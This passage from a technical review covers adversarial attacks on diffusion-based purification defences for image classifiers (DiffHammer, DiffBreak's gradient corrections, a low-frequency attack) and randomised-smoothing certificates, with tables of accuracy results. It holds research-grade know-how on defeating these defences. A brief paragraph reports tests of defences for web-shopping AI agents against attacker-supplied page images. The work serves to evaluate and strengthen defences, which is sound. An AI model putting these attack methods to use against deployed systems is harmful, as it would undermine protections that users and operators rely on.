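The table shows results on 512 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-70-16, a budget of 8/255 and ten draws per step. LM is a defence that adjusts the image to increase its probability under the diffusion model. "Average" is the accuracy over all purifications. In the "no errors" columns, a single error in ten purifications counts as a failure.

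| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, no errors | GDMP, average | GDMP, no errors | LM, average | LM, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| BPDA | 70.7% | 36.7% | 80.6% | 52.0% | 55.3% | 27.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 9.4% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% | 41.6% | 27.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% |

DiffHammer's advantage over PGD was about ten points on DiffPure but only two on LM. With adversarially trained classifiers, DiffHammer made little difference, and purification again usually lowered their average accuracy.

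### When one success is enough

Someone trying to get past a login check or a spam filter may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that defenders should purify an image as many times as the attacker could submit it, and count it as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly every time. A single test can't distinguish an image that fools the classifier 10% of the time from one that fools it 90% of the time.

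With DiffPure, 22.7% of attacked images were classified correctly in all ten tries. If every image had the same 42.5% chance of correct classification on each independent purification, only about one in 5,000 would have been. The risk must therefore vary greatly between images, with some classified correctly nearly every time and others often misclassified.

Some of the errors occur even without an attack. On unperturbed images, the classifier was wrong after 9.0% of single DiffPure purifications, and it misclassified 23.4% of images at least once in ten purifications.

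The count also gives the attacker more than ten tries. The evaluation tests ten purifications after every attack step and keeps the attack's best result, so over 150 steps an image has up to 1,500 chances to cause an error. This is fair if the attacker can submit the image from every step, but it overstates the risk from an attacker who prepares one image in private and then submits it ten times.

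### DiffBreak: errors in the exact gradients

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, an earlier version of which was called *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*, found faults in all the previous implementations they examined:

- Rounding could make the second run use slightly different time steps from the first.
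- In guided defences, the second run could draw different noise, which changes the gradient.
- The software could leave out the path from the input to the loss that runs through the guidance.

They corrected these faults and attacked DiffPure and GDMP again on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks used WideResNet-70-16, a budget of 8/255, ten draws per step and up to 100 steps. Besides the strict count, they tested a majority vote, in which the defence purifies the image ten times and returns the most common label.

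| Attack | DiffPure, no errors | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, no errors | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

For DiffHammer, the corrections lowered the strict figure from 22.7% to 10.2% on DiffPure and from 27.5% to 7.8% on GDMP, though the two teams used different numbers of test images. The corrections had less effect when a single purification decided the label. Even with an attack of only ten steps, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.1% for DiffPure, close to the earlier results of Lee and Kim and of *ADBM*.

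They also used a count that tests only the final image instead of every attack step. The image is purified 20 times, and a single misclassification counts as a failure. With WideResNet-28-10, this left 30.9% accuracy for DiffPure and 10.6% for GDMP. Repeated tries therefore weaken these defences considerably, even when only the final image is tested.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selection of purifications is unnecessary once the gradients are correct, but the evidence is mixed. Selection clearly hurt the attack on GDMP under a majority vote. On DiffPure, the attack with selection succeeded on 18 more of the 256 images under the strict count. They attribute such differences to random variation, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

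On ImageNet, under an attack with a budget of 4/255 and 16 draws per step, DiffPure kept 29.7% accuracy with WideResNet-50-2 and 32.8% with DeiT-S when it took a majority vote over eight purifications. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% and 43.2% with a single purification, which should be easier to attack than a majority vote.

The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, a later defence that generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The loss therefore depends on the input only through the guidance, and differentiating through it requires second derivatives that standard software doesn't compute by default. Without them, the attack has no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. With these derivatives included and 128 draws, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7%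 when a single misclassified draw counted as a successful attack.

### Smooth changes that survive denoising

A majority vote still gave DiffPure some protection against small changes to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues then tried broader changes, which noise is less likely to hide. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours. It learns separate filter weights for every pixel and a direct change to the image to lower the classifier's confidence in the true label. It also keeps a measure of perceptual difference below 0.05.

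With 128 draws on CIFAR-10, this lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% and GDMP's to below 1%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0.4% or less in all six combinations of defence and classifier. An adversarially trained classifier applied after DiffPure had 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for a budget of 8/255, because the attack can change a pixel by more than that. Kassis and colleagues took the perceptual limit from earlier research and didn't run a new study with human viewers. Still, the results fit what Kurakin and colleagues saw in printed photographs, where blur and noise undid many of the finest perturbations.

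### Newer defences and tests

In the outside tests described above, no diffusion purifier came close to its original accuracy against per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. DiffPure with a majority vote had the highest accuracy in the 100-step CIFAR-10 tests with corrected gradients, at 39.5%, well below the roughly 70% that Lee and Kim measured under PGD for the best adversarially trained network of the same type.

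Newer purifiers may do better, but the evidence comes from their designers. *TARO* (2026) tests its defence against the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. A version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust and also resisted images built against that version of DiffPure. The test used 20 draws per step instead of the original attack's 128, so the attack may have been weaker. *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise to make purification more effective.

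The memory and computation needed for exact gradients still limit such tests. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute them with less memory, and describes memory use and unstable results due to randomness as continuing obstacles. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead tests its defence with BPDA and EOT because full gradients take too much computation. It leaves one competing defence out of that test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. BPDA did poorly against DiffPure, so good results in such a test are weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who can compute exact gradients.

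*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, where the attacker could be someone who supplies content for the page. On 60 pages, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%, although the attack averaged over only two noise draws per step.

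## Randomised smoothing: when an attack provably fails

Testing a defence with attacks gives an upper bound on its robustness, while randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label, and calculates how large a perturbation would have to be before it could change that label. Earlier proofs gave smaller limits on the perturbation size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest limit that can be guaranteed from the label counts alone.

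### A vote among noisy copies

The defender starts with any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + n) = c) is highest.

Here n is a list of independent random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The theorem states that g also returns A for x + δ whenever the Euclidean length of δ is below

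R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R is called the certified radius. In practice, the defender sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including white-box attacks with unlimited computing time. It holds for any f, including networks of any size and networks with random steps of their own.

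### Why the vote can't move far

With only two labels, the proof goes as follows:

1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. The noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance ‖δ‖ away. The clouds overlap, so many noisy images could have come from either one.
2. All we know about f is that it gives the label A to at least a share p_A of the first cloud. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, find the one for which A loses the most votes when the cloud moves.
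3. This worst-case classifier withholds A where the second cloud is densest compared with the first. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ.
4. For A to get a share p_A of the first cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. In the second cloud, A's share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other classifier that fits, A keeps at least as many votes.

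The third step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Since f could be the worst-case classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

### An image with a certified radius of 0.64

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the lower bound on p_A is 0.9. The certified radius is

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.2816 ≈ 0.64.

At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the label's share of the vote to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

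Most attacks described so far instead limited the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. This is well outside the certified radius, which allows a change of just under 3/255 when every value changes by the same amount.

Larger images don't help against a perturbation that changes every value by a fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height lets the defender double both the noise and the certified radius. But it also doubles the perturbation's length.

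An attack of length 1.74 may not exist, even though that length is outside the certified radius. The worst-case classifier would give the label only 1.4% of the vote at that length, but a real network may behave very differently. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. Suppose σ = 1, the input is 0, and f returns A everywhere except between −0.52 and 0.52. The noisy input lands outside this band 60% of the time, so the certified radius is only 0.25. But moving the input in either direction takes it away from the centre of the band and raises A's share. No perturbation of any size therefore changes the smoothed label. In contrast, if f is linear and has two labels, an attack always exists just beyond the certified radius.

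### What the guarantee costs

The defender can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then count the votes for it among 100,000 new copies. They use this count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A lower bound of 0.9 requires about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

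The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest certifiable radius is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on the hardware of the time.

Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often, even within the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on what the system does when the procedure abstains.

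Noise also lowers accuracy on clean images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The base classifier was a ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate on clean images without smoothing.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
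|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for the lowest noise level and 1.9 for the middle one. A defender therefore has to choose between high accuracy at small radii and some protection at large ones.

The base classifier also needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply for networks trained only on clean images. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy more for some labels than for others, according to earlier work summarised in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025).

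### Why most random defences have no guarantee

Random resizing and BaRT also classify randomly altered copies of an image, but the proof doesn't apply to them. The proof works because Gaussian noise can turn x and x + δ into many of the same noisy images, and a classifier must treat each of these the same way whichever input it came from. Random cropping doesn't have this effect, because applying the same crop to x and x + δ gives two images that still differ by the cropped perturbation. If the two sets of possible copies have no image in common, a network could classify every copy of x correctly and every copy of x + δ wrongly, so the vote on x would guarantee nothing about x + δ. A defence that includes some noise, as BaRT does, would still need a calculated bound on how much the two sets overlap.

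DiffPure is closer to randomised smoothing because it starts by adding Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for any processing after the noise, so a defender could treat the denoiser and classifier together as f and certify the result with a large vote. But DiffPure's noise level on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of only about 0.17. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the certified radius would be less than 0.7, well below the 1.74 needed to cover all changes of up to 8/255.

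### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

An attacker's rotation or brightness change usually moves an image much too far in Euclidean distance for a pixel-noise certificate to cover it, and such attacks can still be very effective. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

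Li and colleagues therefore randomise the setting of the transformation instead of the pixels. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount to every pixel value, and the defender then adds a second amount to them all, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. If no values are clipped, the two amounts add up to a single brightness shift, and the theorem applies to that one number. With a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, the certificate covers every shift by the attacker of less than 0.3 × 1.2816 ≈ 0.38 in either direction.

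This works for transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable, meaning that applying one twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. They include changes in brightness and contrast, translation, Gaussian blur and compositions of these. For blur, settings drawn from an exponential distribution gave better certificates than settings drawn from a normal distribution. This may be because blurring an image again can only make it blurrier, so the defender has to cover changes in only one direction.

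Rotation and scaling are harder because the software has to interpolate between pixels. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. Li and colleagues sample angles or scaling factors throughout the attacker's range and calculate an upper limit on the interpolation error. The same approach works when rotation or scaling is combined with other transformations.

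For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4%. An ordinary network had a similar accuracy of 31.4% under the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, but that search also shifted the images, and a finer one might have lowered the figure. The certified figure holds for every angle in the range, including those between grid points.

Each certificate covers only the transformations and ranges it was calculated for. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees doesn't cover a rotation of 35 degrees or a rotation followed by a blur.

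A pixel-noise certificate can also cover a perturbation that goes through a transformation t before it reaches the smoothed classifier. The defender certifies the transformed image t(x), and the attack fails if t(x + δ) is within the certified radius of t(x). Flipping or cropping two images never increases the distance between them, but doubling their contrast doubles it.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

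The largest recent claims come from Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, who use a different noise level σᵢ for each pixel value. The guarantee then covers every perturbation with

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

These perturbations form a stretched ball that extends furthest along the pixels with the most noise. The certified radius still depends on the pixel with the least noise, because the attacker can put the whole change there.

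On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report 65% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. On ImageNet, they report 38% at a radius of 3.5, compared with 19%.

These figures probably don't describe a defence that anyone could deploy. They come from a version in which a small network uses the clean image to set the noise levels and a fixed offset for each pixel. The proof keeps these values the same when the attacker changes the image, but a deployed system receives only the attacked image and would have to compute them from that. In an extreme case, the small network could detect a cat in the clean image and add an offset that looks like a cat. The certificate would then be very large, but a real attacker could fool the small network.

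Hong and colleagues argue that their proof is sound because the noise depends only on the clean image. This makes the proof valid for fixed noise, but it doesn't solve how to choose that noise during an attack. Their other versions avoid this problem by using the same noise pattern for every image. These improved certified accuracy at a given radius only slightly, and one lowered it on CIFAR-10.

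In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level for each image in a way that works on attacked images. They prove that the level can depend on the image as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. To ensure this, they choose it with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their chances of error add up.

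The next table compares their method on ImageNet with smoothing at a fixed noise level. The fixed-noise rows from 2025 use a method from 2023 that removes the noise with one step of a diffusion model before classifying the image.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019), σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
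| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Most of the progress since 2019 comes from better base classifiers. A newer method that chooses the noise for each image beat an earlier method of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 was slightly better than both. The newer method's advantage is that one system has high accuracy at small radii and can also certify some images at a radius of 2. It takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

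Certified accuracy remains far below the accuracy that other defences keep under known attacks. On CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues list at a radius of 0.5 is 57.0%, while DiffPure kept 79.5% when Lee and Kim attacked it with the same Euclidean budget. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover a change of 8/255 to every value, the new method certifies 8.8% of images, while the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 66.0% under attack at 8/255. This second comparison especially disadvantages smoothing, because a radius of 1.75 also covers much larger changes to a few pixels. These are different models, so the gaps don't show how far each certificate falls short of its own model's true robustness.

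Lin and colleagues instead try to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. They treat the network as roughly linear near the image, use this to estimate how noise would affect its scores, and draw random samples from the estimated distribution of probabilities, which avoids running the network on thousands of noisy copies. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and nearly ten times the speed, without needing to train on noise. They also give a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but their confidence bound accounts for the randomness of the samples and not for errors in the linear approximation. Ordinary smoothing has no such errors because it runs the real network on every noisy copy.
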